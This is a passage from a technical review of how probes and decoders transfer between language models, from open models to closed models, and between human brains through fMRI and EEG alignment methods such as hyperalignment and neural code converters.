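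*Activation verbalizers* are decoders that describe a hidden state in words. The decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about a text from only a model's hidden state for that text. Earlier decoders mostly explained states from their own model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for several models, with an adapter for each model and layer that turns a hidden state into a few vectors in the decoder's input format.

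The researchers first train the adapter so that the frozen decoder can reconstruct the text up to the point where the state was recorded. They then train the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the decoder to answer questions such as "What was this person's profession?" To move to a new network, they freeze those extra weights and train only a new adapter.

This worked as well as full training. A decoder whose extra weights came from Llama-3.1-8B's states was given a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. Its answers about Qwen's states had a word-overlap score of 0.260, where 1 is an exact match with the reference answer, against 0.254 when both stages used Qwen. Two earlier methods that trained Qwen to explain its own states scored 0.198 and 0.235. Using a 4-billion-parameter decoder to explain a 12-billion-parameter model took less than half the training time of having the larger model explain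 itself, but the quality was slightly lower.

The new adapter is large, though. The standard version has about 241 million weights, about 14 times as many as an affine map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces. An adapter this large, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, can learn a good deal on its own, so the result is weaker evidence of how similar the two networks are than a result from a frozen probe. The best scores also came from layer 0, where the state has undergone little processing, and every question concerned the input text. The results show that the verbalizer can recover facts about what a model has read from its hidden states, but not that it can predict what the model will do.

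### Matching without known pairs

All the methods so far need some inputs that both networks have processed. Without them, we can only compare the shapes of the two networks' sets of states. Suppose one network has three examples, and the distances are 1 from P to Q, 2 from Q to R and 2.5 from P to R. Another network has three unnamed points, and the distances are 2 from $u$ to $v$, 1 from $v$ to $w$ and 2.5 from $u$ to $w$. Then $v$ must be Q, since its distances to the other two points are 1 and 2, so $w$ is P and $u$ is R. If all three distances were equal, we could not match the points this way.

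Bakker and Louizos computed the angles between all pairs of their 600 safety anchors in each model, shuffled one model's anchors, and gave the matching procedure only the two tables of angles. The procedure summarises each anchor by how its distances to the others are distributed, first pairs anchors with similar summaries, and then adjusts the pairs to make all the distances agree as well as possible. It matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching.

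Probes that used the recovered matching had an average AUROC of 79.0, compared with 83.2 for the true matching and 54.8 for random ones. The procedure got four in five anchors wrong, but this lowered AUROC by only about four points, perhaps because it often confuses an anchor with a similar one. The results were much better for related models than for unrelated ones. On Toxic-chat prompts, the procedure recovered 46.8% of anchors for models from the same family, and borrowed probes did as well as with the true matching. For models from different families, it recovered 5.3%, and the probes had an AUROC of 68.8, compared with 84.6 for the true matching.

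Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, go further and translate between text-embedding models with no shared texts at all. Their motive is security. Someone who steals a database of embeddings, without the texts or the model that made them, might translate the vectors into the space of a known model and extract information about the texts. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator

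$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$$

where $A_1$ converts embeddings from the first model into a common format, $T$ is a network shared by both directions, and $B_2$ converts the result into the second model's format. Since no text has a known translation, the training relies on other constraints. Separate networks learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding there and back must return the original, as in the maps that Chen and colleagues trained, and the translation must preserve dot products between embeddings. (Researchers who calibrate brain decoders without labels face a similar problem.)

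Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator on a million short texts per model, with no overlap between the two sets. To test it, they translated the embeddings of 65,536 new texts in batches of 8,192 and checked whether the nearest genuine embedding in the batch belonged to the same text. The embeddings of three of their five main models already matched without translation, so the test was easy for them. For the 14 pairings where untranslated embeddings never matched, vec2vec found the right text 82 to 100% of the time. Standard matching algorithms found none, even though they had the correct embeddings to choose from. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts for each pair.

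All of those texts came from the same source as the training data, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On clinical notes, the translator from the GTR model to E5 found the right text only 1% of the time, down from 84%. The average cosine similarity between translated and genuine embeddings hardly changed (0.82 against 0.83). Clinical notes are presumably so similar that a translation can land in the right region without landing near the right note. Gorbett and Jana's affine maps had a similar weakness when fitted on unrelated text.

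## Predicting a closed model from an open model's activations

Fitted maps and anchors both need the new network's hidden states, if only for one pass over a few hundred examples. Many widely used language models are closed, meaning their owners sell the output but publish neither weights nor activations. To predict a closed model's mistakes, researchers can still look for signs of them in the activations of an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Below, A is the open model and B is the closed one.

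Here the researcher fits a new probe on the hidden states of the open model, A, using labels from the behaviour of the closed model, B, instead of transferring a decoder between the networks.

### Forecasting an answer and grading one

In the same-question procedure, the researcher asks B a few thousand questions, grades the answers, and runs the same questions through A. The researcher then trains the probe to predict B's grade from A's hidden state at the end of the question. For a new question, only A has to run, so the prediction is available before B answers. A company could use these predictions to send each question to the cheapest model that will probably get it right.

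The other procedure starts after B has answered. A processes the question, any source documents and B's answer, and the probe takes A's activations on the answer as input. The label usually records whether human annotators found a *hallucination* in the answer, meaning a claim that is false or that the documents don't support.

The first procedure is a real forecast, because A's states for the question contain nothing that B computed. In the second, the text that A processes already contains B's mistake, so the probe only has to detect it.

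### What shared errors achieve by themselves

Suppose that A and B each answer 80% of questions correctly and are both wrong on 12%. The rest of the table follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 72% | 8% |
| A wrong | 8% | 12% |

Suppose a probe detects A's errors perfectly but carries no information specific to B. Used to predict whether B answers correctly, it is right on 72 + 12 = 84% of questions, compared with 80% for always guessing "correct". It is wrong on the other 16%, where only one of the models errs. It catches 60% of B's errors (12 of every 20).

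More generally, if A errs at rate $e_A$, B errs at rate $e_B$ and both err at rate $j$, this forecast is right at a rate of

$$1 - e_A - e_B + 2j$$

which beats the constant guess, $1 - e_B$, only when $j > e_A/2$. B has to share more than half of A's errors. If the two models erred independently, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and the forecast would be right on only 68%.

B's average accuracy is therefore the first baseline to beat. AUROC accounts for it, because a constant guess scores 0.5, but not for question difficulty. For a score with only two values, AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, so a perfect detector of A's errors, with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 on B, gets 0.75. Mixing datasets inflates AUROC further. If a test has equal numbers of easy questions, of which B gets 90% right, and hard ones, of which it gets 40% right, a score that only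 identifies which set a question came from has an AUROC of about 0.77. A classifier that uses the question's text can often identify the set, so it is the most important baseline.

### How often language models make the same errors

When two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling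 for company.

The overlap can be larger on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. There is less evidence comparing models from different large closed providers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 very hard science questions. Its test for excess agreement on wrong answers used 12 shared failures, and the result was not statistically significant.

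In the 80% example, HELM's figure would mean that A and B give the same wrong answer on 0.6 × 12 = 7.2% of questions. Copying A's answer, which requires no activations, would then match B's answer on 79.2% of all questions, including 36% of the questions B gets wrong. A study that claims to predict B's particular mistakes from A's hidden states should report how well A's answers predict them.

### Probes on the same question

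Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, predicted whether closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would answer questions correctly. They recorded the hidden state at each question's last token in six open models, compressed it to 100 numbers and used it to fit a predictor for each closed model. On 9,662 questions from ten benchmarks, the predictors using Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the open models, had AUROCs of 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.844 for GPT-5 and 0.798 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

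Across the eleven models in this collection, a small network that used the open models' internal states averaged 0.856, and the best router that used only the question's text averaged 0.804. Relative to chance (0.5), the text-only router therefore achieved 85% of the network's gain (0.304/0.356).

In a second set of 14,469 questions, some of the models to be predicted were open, so Varshney and colleagues could compare a model's own states with another model's.

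| Predicted model | AUROC from its own states | AUROC from Qwen3.5-122B's states |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 0.852 |

Qwen's states predicted every other open model's mistakes at least as well as that model's own states did. A probe on GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.804 on that model and 0.826 on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas it should have done best on GPT-OSS-120B if it had detected something particular to that model. Scores depended far more on which open model supplied the states than on which model was being predicted, as one would expect if the probes mostly detect how hard a question is and some networks represent difficulty better than others.

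The collection also combines a broad exam (MMLU-Pro), programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, so a probe can score much better just by recognising which source a question came from. When Varshney and colleagues trained without Humanity's Last Exam and tested only on it, the average AUROC fell to 0.637. This still beat the text-only routers, none of which exceeded 0.554.

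Ashuach and colleagues found little difference between own-state and other-state probes on full test sets. They also tested how much of the signal comes from the topic. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran that list through the model, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On three sets of factual questions, the probe kept 54 to 75% of the above-chance score it had with full questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it kept 76%. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, it fell to chance. So whether a model answers a factual question correctly depends heavily on how familiar the subject is to it, and a subject obscure to one model is usually obscure to others trained on similar text.

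Equal scores can also mean that neither probe has learned much. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) fine-tuned whole models to predict correctness from the question alone, a more flexible method than probing. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always guessing "correct" would have done about as well. The tie is therefore weak evidence that Llama's states hold no private information about its mistakes.

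### The questions on which the models disagree

The direct test, used by Ashuach and colleagues, is to rescore the probe on only the questions where exactly one of A and B is right. Shared difficulty is of little use there, since one of the models got each question right. In the 80% example, the perfect detector of A's errors has an AUROC of 0.75 on all questions and exactly 0 on this subset. The training set still has to contain all the questions. If it contained only disagreements, "A is wrong" would always mean "B is right", and the probe could score well by detecting A's errors and predicting the opposite for B.

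The test also works for closed models, because it needs only graded answers from A and B. However, it leaves less data. Ashuach and colleagues had between 805 and 2,320 disagreements per pair of models on each factual dataset, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K.

On factual questions, they found a small but consistent advantage for a model's own states, but this result looks weaker once the scores are calculated. They report each advantage both as a difference in AUROC and as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and dividing one by the other recovers the two AUROCs. The table gives approximate AUROC ranges for three models and three factual datasets, averaged over layers, in the version of the experiment that also includes a 32-billion-parameter model as a source of states.

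| Probe reads | All questions | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| the predicted model's own states | 0.74–0.80 | 0.50–0.57 |
| the best other model's states | 0.73–0.81 | 0.48–0.56 |

On disputed questions, then, even a probe with full access to the model does little better than chance, scoring about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. The other model's probe is also at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own network's errors now pushes its predictions in the wrong direction. This may account for part of the gap. These probes read the state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. The probes that Bakker and Louizos moved between open models did predict particular choices, including wrong ones, but they read states from the moment of answering, which are unavailable for a closed model.

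Some of what is particular to B can be predicted without the activations. Picking the right model for each question also tests this, because difficulty that all models share gives no reason to prefer one. In the first collection, the best single model answered 65.4% of questions correctly. Varshney and colleagues' router, which chose among eleven models using the open models' states, gained 10.9 points over that, and the best text-only router gained 8.3. In the second collection the gains were 1.2 and 1.1 points. Most of the gain is therefore available from the question's text, and the activations add 2.6 points in the first collection and 0.1 in the second.

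The same figures give an upper limit on the accuracy of routing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a system that returns one of its models' answers can't be right more often than at least one of those models is. In the second collection, a perfect router would score 89.4%, and the best single model scored 82.2%. The best model was therefore wrong on 17.8% of questions, and every model was wrong on 10.6%. Routing could not correct those shared failures, which make up 60% of the best model's errors.

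So a same-question probe mainly detects how difficult a question is for both models, along with some information about which subjects B is good at. The evidence that A's activations carry anything more about B is weak. Probes modestly outperform text-only classifiers, but this could be because they estimate difficulty better. Varshney and colleagues also report AUROC over all questions, without a separate score for disagreements.

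### Reading the closed model's text

Surrogate detectors have had better results, but on an easier problem. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset in which six models answer questions, summarise or describe data using supplied documents, and annotators mark unsupported passages. The researchers ran an open model on the documents, question and answer, averaged its middle-layer states over the answer's tokens, and fitted a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled answers. On 2,700 other answers, probes on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894.

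The table compares the best probe's score on each model's answers with that of LettuceDetect, a text-only detector trained on the same annotations.

| Author of the answer | Answers with a hallucination | LettuceDetect | Probe on Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
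| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| all together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The pooled score, 0.894, is higher than the average over the six models that wrote the answers, 0.857. Pooling raises the score because a detector gets credit for scoring GPT-4's answers lower overall than Mistral's, even if it can't separate good answers from faulty ones within either set. Answer length alone gives 0.664. The margin over the text-only detector is largest for the two closed models, but GPT-4 wrote only 42 of the faulty answers, so the score on its answers is uncertain. All six models date from 2023.

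The probe's accuracy seems to depend little on which model wrote the answer. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of training, the probe's score on that model's answers changed by no more than about 0.02. Xiao and colleagues found something similar for a fine-tuned judge that sees the question and the chosen option. Removing the name of the model that chose the option lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Both results suggest that the detector compares an answer with the documents, or with what the open model has learned about the world.

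Activations are still more useful than the open model's stated opinion. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompting would probably close some of the gap.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found that the reader's size made little difference. Seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth. The classifier's inputs also include word overlap with the source and the score of a separate hallucination detector, so it isn't a pure test of activations. It also generalised poorly. On a benchmark held out of training, all seven readers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad answers) 5 to 8 points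 below that of a text-only verifier.

Few studies compare a surrogate's states with those of the model that wrote the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes on five models typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their usual result when applied to another model's text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) covers the harder task of finding the exact token at which a hallucination starts. It compares Mistral-7B's own states with those of the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, which processed Mistral's text. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would get about 0.005. With the best classifier, SmolLM2's states scored 0.242 and Mistral's 0.221, but with the simplest, SmolLM2's scored 0.130 and Mistral's 0.172. The test contained only 57 such tokens and each classifier was trained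 once, so the results show at most that a small surrogate's states can come close to those of the model that wrote the text.

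## Brain decoders applied to other people

The owner of a closed language model can withhold its activations. Researchers can record activity in a human brain, though only coarsely, and neuroscientists have long tried to read one person's recordings with a decoder fitted on another's. A *brain decoder* predicts what someone is seeing, hearing or doing from such a recording. Call the person whose recordings trained the decoder the *home person*, and anyone else it is applied to a *new person*. (Papers call the home person the "target" or "reference" subject, and the new person the "source", "goal" or "left-out" subject.)

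Most of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called *voxels*, each two or three millimetres wide. The response to one picture is a list with one number per voxel, which corresponds to a network's hidden state.

### Why matching the anatomy is not enough

Brains are conventionally compared by *anatomical alignment*, in which software warps each brain scan until its folds match a standard template, so that a given position is roughly the same place in everyone. This lines up large areas, such as the region that processes faces, but not the finer patterns inside them.

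Suppose two neighbouring voxels in the motor cortex respond (3, 1) when person A presses the index finger and (1, 3) when A presses the middle finger. In person B, the same two voxels respond the other way round. A decoder fitted on A, which picks the index finger whenever the first voxel responds more strongly, gets all of B's presses wrong. Pooling the two people's data doesn't help, because both fingers then have an average response of (2, 2).

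Real recordings have the same problem. *The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots two people's raw responses to the same pictures. One person's responses to different pictures lie closer together than the two people's responses to the same picture.

*Functional alignment* matches brains by what they respond to. Usually, two people see the same pictures or films in the scanner, and researchers fit a map that converts one person's responses into the other's. These shared stimuli serve the same purpose as the paired inputs in the earlier sections.

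### Rotations, shared responses and regressions

The best-known method is *hyperalignment*, which Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, explain in terms much like those of the restaurant example. Two brains can hold the same information on different axes, so the method looks for the rotation that brings their responses together. Let $B_i$ be person $i$'s data, with one row per stimulus (or moment of a film) and one column per voxel. Hyperalignment finds a matrix $R_i$ for each of $N$ people that minimises

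$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert B_i R_i - M\rVert_F^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i R_i$$

where $M$ is the group's average response in the common space. Each $R_i$ is *orthogonal*, meaning that it may only rotate or reflect. It therefore leaves the distances between any two of a person's responses unchanged. In the finger example, a reflection that swaps B's two voxels turns B's responses into A's.

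For two people the best rotation has a formula, known as the Procrustes solution. If $X$ holds the new person's responses and $Y$ the home person's responses to the same stimuli, then

$$X^{\top} Y = U \Sigma V^{\top} \quad\text{gives}\quad R = U V^{\top}$$

where the left-hand equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Dropping the stretch $\Sigma$ leaves the rotation. For a larger group, the procedure aligns the second person to the first, the third to the average of those two, and so on, then repeats the alignment against the resulting average.

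The *shared response model* assumes that the common part of the responses is simpler than any one brain. In the form that *Fast shared response model for fMRI data* (2019) uses,

$$B_i = S\,W_i + E_i, \qquad W_i W_i^{\top} = I$$

Here $S$ is a set of $k$ response patterns that everyone shares, $W_i$ describes how those patterns are laid out across person $i$'s voxels, and $E_i$ is the remainder. The number $k$ is much smaller than the number of voxels. Multiplying a person's data by $W_i^{\top}$ gives $S$ plus noise, so a decoder fitted on the home person's $B W^{\top}$ can run on the new person's. The model puts everything peculiar to one person into $E_i$ along with the scanner noise. This helps in decoding what everyone saw but discards what distinguishes one person from another. Because each shared pattern can draw on voxels from anywhere in the region, *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach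 for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI* (2016) fits the model to small patches of the brain to find where the shared information is.

A *neural code converter* predicts the home person's voxel activity from the new person's, without being restricted to rotations. It usually predicts each voxel as a weighted sum of the new person's voxels, fitted with the same ridge regression that Sadeghi and Becker used between language models.

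Other methods stay closer to the anatomy. *Aligning Brain Functions Boosts the Decoding of Visual Semantics in Novel Subjects* (Thual, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport to match each of the new person's voxels to a weighted set of voxels that respond similarly in the person the decoder was trained on. The method penalises matches that separate neighbouring voxels. It improved decoding by up to 75% over anatomical alignment in people whose data was not used to train the decoder.

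### A clean comparison with four fingers

*Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* (Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues, 2021) compared anatomical alignment, hyperalignment and a person's own decoder on one task. Seventeen healthy people pressed one of four fingers of the right hand on cue, 40 times each, during about an hour of scanning. A classifier then used activity in the motor and touch areas of the cortex to predict which finger a person had pressed. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

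They also refitted the rotations without the data from one or more fingers, then applied them to all four. The last column gives the accuracy on the fingers left out of the fitting.

| Classifier trained on | Fingers used to fit the rotation | Accuracy on all fingers | Accuracy on unseen fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same person | – | 94.7% | – |
| 16 other people, anatomical alignment | – | 46.0% | – |
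| 16 other people, hyperalignment | 4 | 88.8% | – |
| 16 other people, hyperalignment | 3 | 80.6% | 69.3% |
| 16 other people, hyperalignment | 2 | 66.5% | 56.9% |
| 16 other people, hyperalignment | 1 | 35.6% | – |

Hyperalignment scored 88.8%, compared with 94.7% for within-person classifiers and 25% for guessing, so it kept 92% of the within-person advantage over guessing. Anatomical alignment kept 30%. Anatomical alignment fails because the warped voxels don't correspond across people, not because warping damages the data. A classifier trained and tested on one person's warped data still scored 94.0%.

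On its own, the 88.8% would be weaker evidence of a shared code. Presses can be paired across people only by finger, so the rotation has just four kinds of event to line up. If the average responses for the four fingers were equally far apart from one another in each brain, a rotation could match one brain's responses to another's even if the brains shared no code. A stronger form of this effect let Smith and colleagues join unrelated networks.

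The unseen fingers are a better test. A classifier can recognise one unseen finger by elimination, because the response resembles none of the other three. With two unseen fingers, eliminating the others and then guessing would be right at most 50% of the time. The observed accuracy was 56.9%, which is modest evidence that the layout of the fingers is similar across people. In a subset of 11 people, Kilmarx and colleagues found that neighbouring fingers produce more similar responses than distant ones, particularly the ring and little fingers. A rotation could use this pattern if everyone shares it.

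Aligning a new person to a template already built from the other 16 worked as well as building a new template that included that person. Two of the eight runs, or 40 presses, were enough. The aim was to help stroke patients who can't move one finger separately, by inferring from healthy people what the missing response should look like. All 17 people were healthy and young, so nobody has shown that it works for patients.

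### When other people's data beat one's own

In the finger experiment, each person's own decoder did better, but a decoder trained on other people can do better when data are noisier or scarcer. *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation* reports an experiment in which people only imagined moving an arm, and a hyperaligned classifier trained on other people significantly outperformed each person's own. Kilmarx and colleagues note that within-person accuracy in that experiment was only 48.3%, and that aligning a new person to a finished template lowered accuracy by 12.5%. Thual and colleagues found that a decoder trained on another person, after alignment, outperformed the new person's own when fewer than 100 minutes of the new person's recordings were available.

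The accuracy of a decoder trained on the new network itself is a reliable upper limit for transferred decoders only when there is plenty of data from that network. A decoder fitted on a short scan is poor because it has few examples, and a transferred decoder may beat it simply because it was trained on more. This matters less for language models, because researchers can run as many prompts as they like through the new model, although they still need labels.

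### Rebuilding the pictures people saw

Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024), in *Through their eyes*, transferred between people a decoder that reconstructs whole photographs, whereas a finger classifier only chooses among four options. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at thousands of photographs in a 7-tesla scanner. Each of the four people they studied saw 8,859 pictures unique to that person and 982 that all four saw.

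The decoder was trained on pictures that only the first person saw. It predicts features of a picture from brain activity, and an image generator turns those features into a photograph. The other three people's brain activity was then aligned to the first person's, using up to 952 pictures that all four saw. Anatomical alignment gave results barely above chance. Hyperalignment did much better, and ridge regression did best, coming close to the first person's own scores. If that holds, a new person would need about a tenth of the usual scanning.

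The scores with all 952 pictures are probably too high, because Ferrante and colleagues tested on the same 952 pictures they had used to fit the alignment. They consider this fair because the decoder was not trained on those pictures, but the alignment was fitted to the home person's response to each one. A regression over thousands of voxels can partly memorise 952 responses. To the extent that it did, the decoder's input was close to the home person's own recording, which would produce scores close to the home person's. The overlap also favours ridge regression over a rotation, since a more flexible map memorises more easily. It affects the results for smaller shares less, because an alignment fitted on a tenth of the common pictures did not use the other nine-tenths. Those scores were lower but still above chance.

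Ferrante and colleagues also tested the same home decoder on other datasets. BOLD5000 was recorded on a weaker 3-tesla scanner, with pictures shown at a slower pace, but three of its participants had seen 1,000 pictures that also appear in the Natural Scenes Dataset. THINGS shares no pictures with the Natural Scenes Dataset, so they matched 1,000 pairs of pictures with similar content. The table gives the accuracy of choosing the right picture from two candidates, averaged over three people in each dataset, where guessing would score 50%. One measure uses the finished reconstruction, and the other uses the features decoded from the brain before the image generator runs.

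| New person's dataset | Measured on | Person's own decoder | Transferred decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD5000 | reconstructed picture | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| BOLD5000 | decoded features | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| THINGS | reconstructed picture | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| THINGS | decoded features | 80.9% | 63.2% |

On the reconstructions, the transferred decoder kept 65% of the advantage over guessing for BOLD5000 and 45% for THINGS. It beat the person's own decoder on BOLD5000's decoded features, possibly because the transferred decoder had more and better training data. For THINGS, the scanner, the pictures and the quality of the pairing all changed at once, so the larger loss can't be attributed to any one of them.

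The reconstructions from different people looked alike. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that brain activity may combine a shared concept with an individual perception, and that alignment keeps the concept while treating the individual part as noise. If so, the transferred decoder recovers what was in the picture but not how the particular person saw it.

### Converters that need no shared pictures

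Most datasets have no stimuli in common. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, removed the requirement by changing what the converter is trained to do. The home person's decoder predicts the features that an image network, VGG19, computes for the picture the person is looking at. The converter $\Phi$ turns the new person's activity $x_i$ into a pattern over the home person's voxels. Training freezes the decoder and adjusts the converter until the decoder's output matches the features of the picture that the new person saw. With $v_{il}$ for those features at layer $l$, and $W_l$ and $b_l$ for the decoder's weights, the converter minimises the *content loss*

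$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_i \sum_l \eta_l\, \big\lVert v_{il} - \big(W_l\,\Phi(x_i) + b_l\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The weight $\eta_l$ stops layers with large values from dominating. The formula does not use the home person's response to the picture, so the two people need not have seen the same pictures.

The converter is a stitching layer: the new person's brain acts as the early layers and the home person's decoder acts as the late ones. Training the converter with content loss corresponds to training a stitching layer on labels. Training it with ridge regression, which Wang and colleagues call "brain loss", corresponds to direct matching. Their main comparison used five people, each with responses to 1,200 training pictures. The two kinds of training differed much as they do for image networks. Content loss gave better decoding, but the brain-loss converter's patterns were as close to the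 home person's real responses as the content-loss converter's, or slightly closer. Reconstructions through either converter were slightly worse than those from a person's own decoder.

### Could a converter succeed without shared codes?

In principle, it could. Suppose that someone fits an ordinary decoder $g$ on the new person, with no reference to anyone else. For each layer of features, the converter could then be

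$$\Phi(x) = W^{+}\big(g(x) - b\big)$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Feeding this to the home decoder gives back $g(x)$, or the closest thing to it that the home decoder can output. Such a converter would work for any two brains that both carry information about pictures, however differently they arrange it. Wang and colleagues' converter is a nonlinear network with two hidden layers, so it is flexible enough to learn something of this kind.

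The test pictures came from 50 object categories absent from training, so the converter can't be mapping a fixed list of classes to convenient locations, as Smith and colleagues' stitching layers did. In a stricter control, the researchers split the training categories between the two people, and accuracy hardly changed. The alignment therefore doesn't depend on both people having seen the same pictures or categories.

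Wang and colleagues also tested whether the converted patterns work only with the decoder used to train the converter. They fitted a second decoder on the same person as the first, but for the features of a different image network (CLIP-ViT), and applied it to patterns from the VGG19-trained converter. It did about as well as on a person's own data. The converted patterns are therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of the first decoder, though both decoders learned from the same recordings.

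The converted patterns also correlated with the home person's measured responses to the same test pictures. This shows that the converter produces realistic activity, unlike the label-trained stitching layers whose states Balogh and Jelasity could easily tell from genuine ones. It does not prove that the two people share a code. The home decoder reflects how the home person responds to pictures, so a pattern that decodes to the right features will tend to resemble the right response. A converter could produce such patterns by decoding the new person's activity into picture content and writing that content out in the home person's format, even if the two codes were unrelated.

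The simplicity of the conversion bears more directly on the question. Linear converters performed about as well as nonlinear ones, and conversion worked best between visual areas at the same level of the processing hierarchy. Converters fitted on 300 to 600 responses, at most around an hour of scanning, still produced recognisable pictures. Wang and colleagues say that fitting a feature decoder takes more data, and a converter that had to learn picture content from scratch should need as much as a decoder does. The frozen home decoder may account for part of the saving, because it already restricts the output to plausible combinations of features.

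Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, go further by removing picture features from the alignment. They trained a separate encoder for each of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each encoder learned to predict the representation of hidden patches of cortex from the visible patches, using a different showing of the same picture, so only the part of the response that repeats across showings was useful to represent. No encoder received a picture or anything computed from one. Jassim and colleagues then used orthogonal maps to match the encoders' outputs across people by their internal geometry alone, with no shared pictures. A reconstruction or captioning head trained on one person ran unchanged on another and kept most of its within-person performance.

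A rotation preserves every distance, so it can't decode one person's activity and re-encode it for another. For a rotation to work, the encoders must already arrange pictures in similar ways. Its success is therefore better evidence of a shared code than the success of a content-loss converter. However, the result comes from only four people in one scanner, and the encoders all have the same design, which may contribute some of the similarity.

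Other systems learn one common space for everyone, without explicit alignment. *Duala* (2026) argues that these systems can neglect differences between individual stimuli and distort the stimulus classes for new people. Huo and colleagues attempt the hardest version, reconstructing pictures for someone who has supplied no calibration data. They train a model to separate what the picture contributes to a recording from what the person, the dataset and the trial contribute.

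### Going through the average person

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, is cheaper and noisier than fMRI. EEG decoders usually do retrieval, in which the decoder uses a person's response to try to pick the picture they saw from 200 candidates. A random guess is right 0.5% of the time. One encoder, trained on several people, turns responses into vectors meant to be close to those an image network gives for the same pictures.

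The encoder does badly on a new person until someone calibrates it. Existing methods align the new person's vectors directly with the image vectors. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, align them first with the average person. To see why this might help, write the vector for person $p$ and picture $i$ as

$$h_{p,i} = v_i + \delta_i + e_{p,i}$$

where $v_i$ is the image vector, $\delta_i$ is a deviation from it that everyone shares, and $e_{p,i}$ is an independent individual part with average squared length $\eta^2$. The expected squared distance from a new person's vector is then

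$$\underbrace{\eta^2 + \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}_{\text{to the image}}, \qquad \underbrace{2\eta^2}_{\text{to one other person}}, \qquad \underbrace{\eta^2 + \eta^2/n}_{\text{to the average of } n \text{ people}}$$

If $\eta^2 = 1$, $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = 0.5$ and $n = 9$, a new person's distance is 1.5 to the image, 2 to another person and 1.11 to the average of the nine. Averaging cancels the individual parts but keeps the shared deviation, which the image lacks. The average was also closest in the measurements. Before any calibration, a new person's responses had a CKA of 0.72 with the average of nine other people, 0.59 with the image vectors, and 0.62 with the most similar single person.

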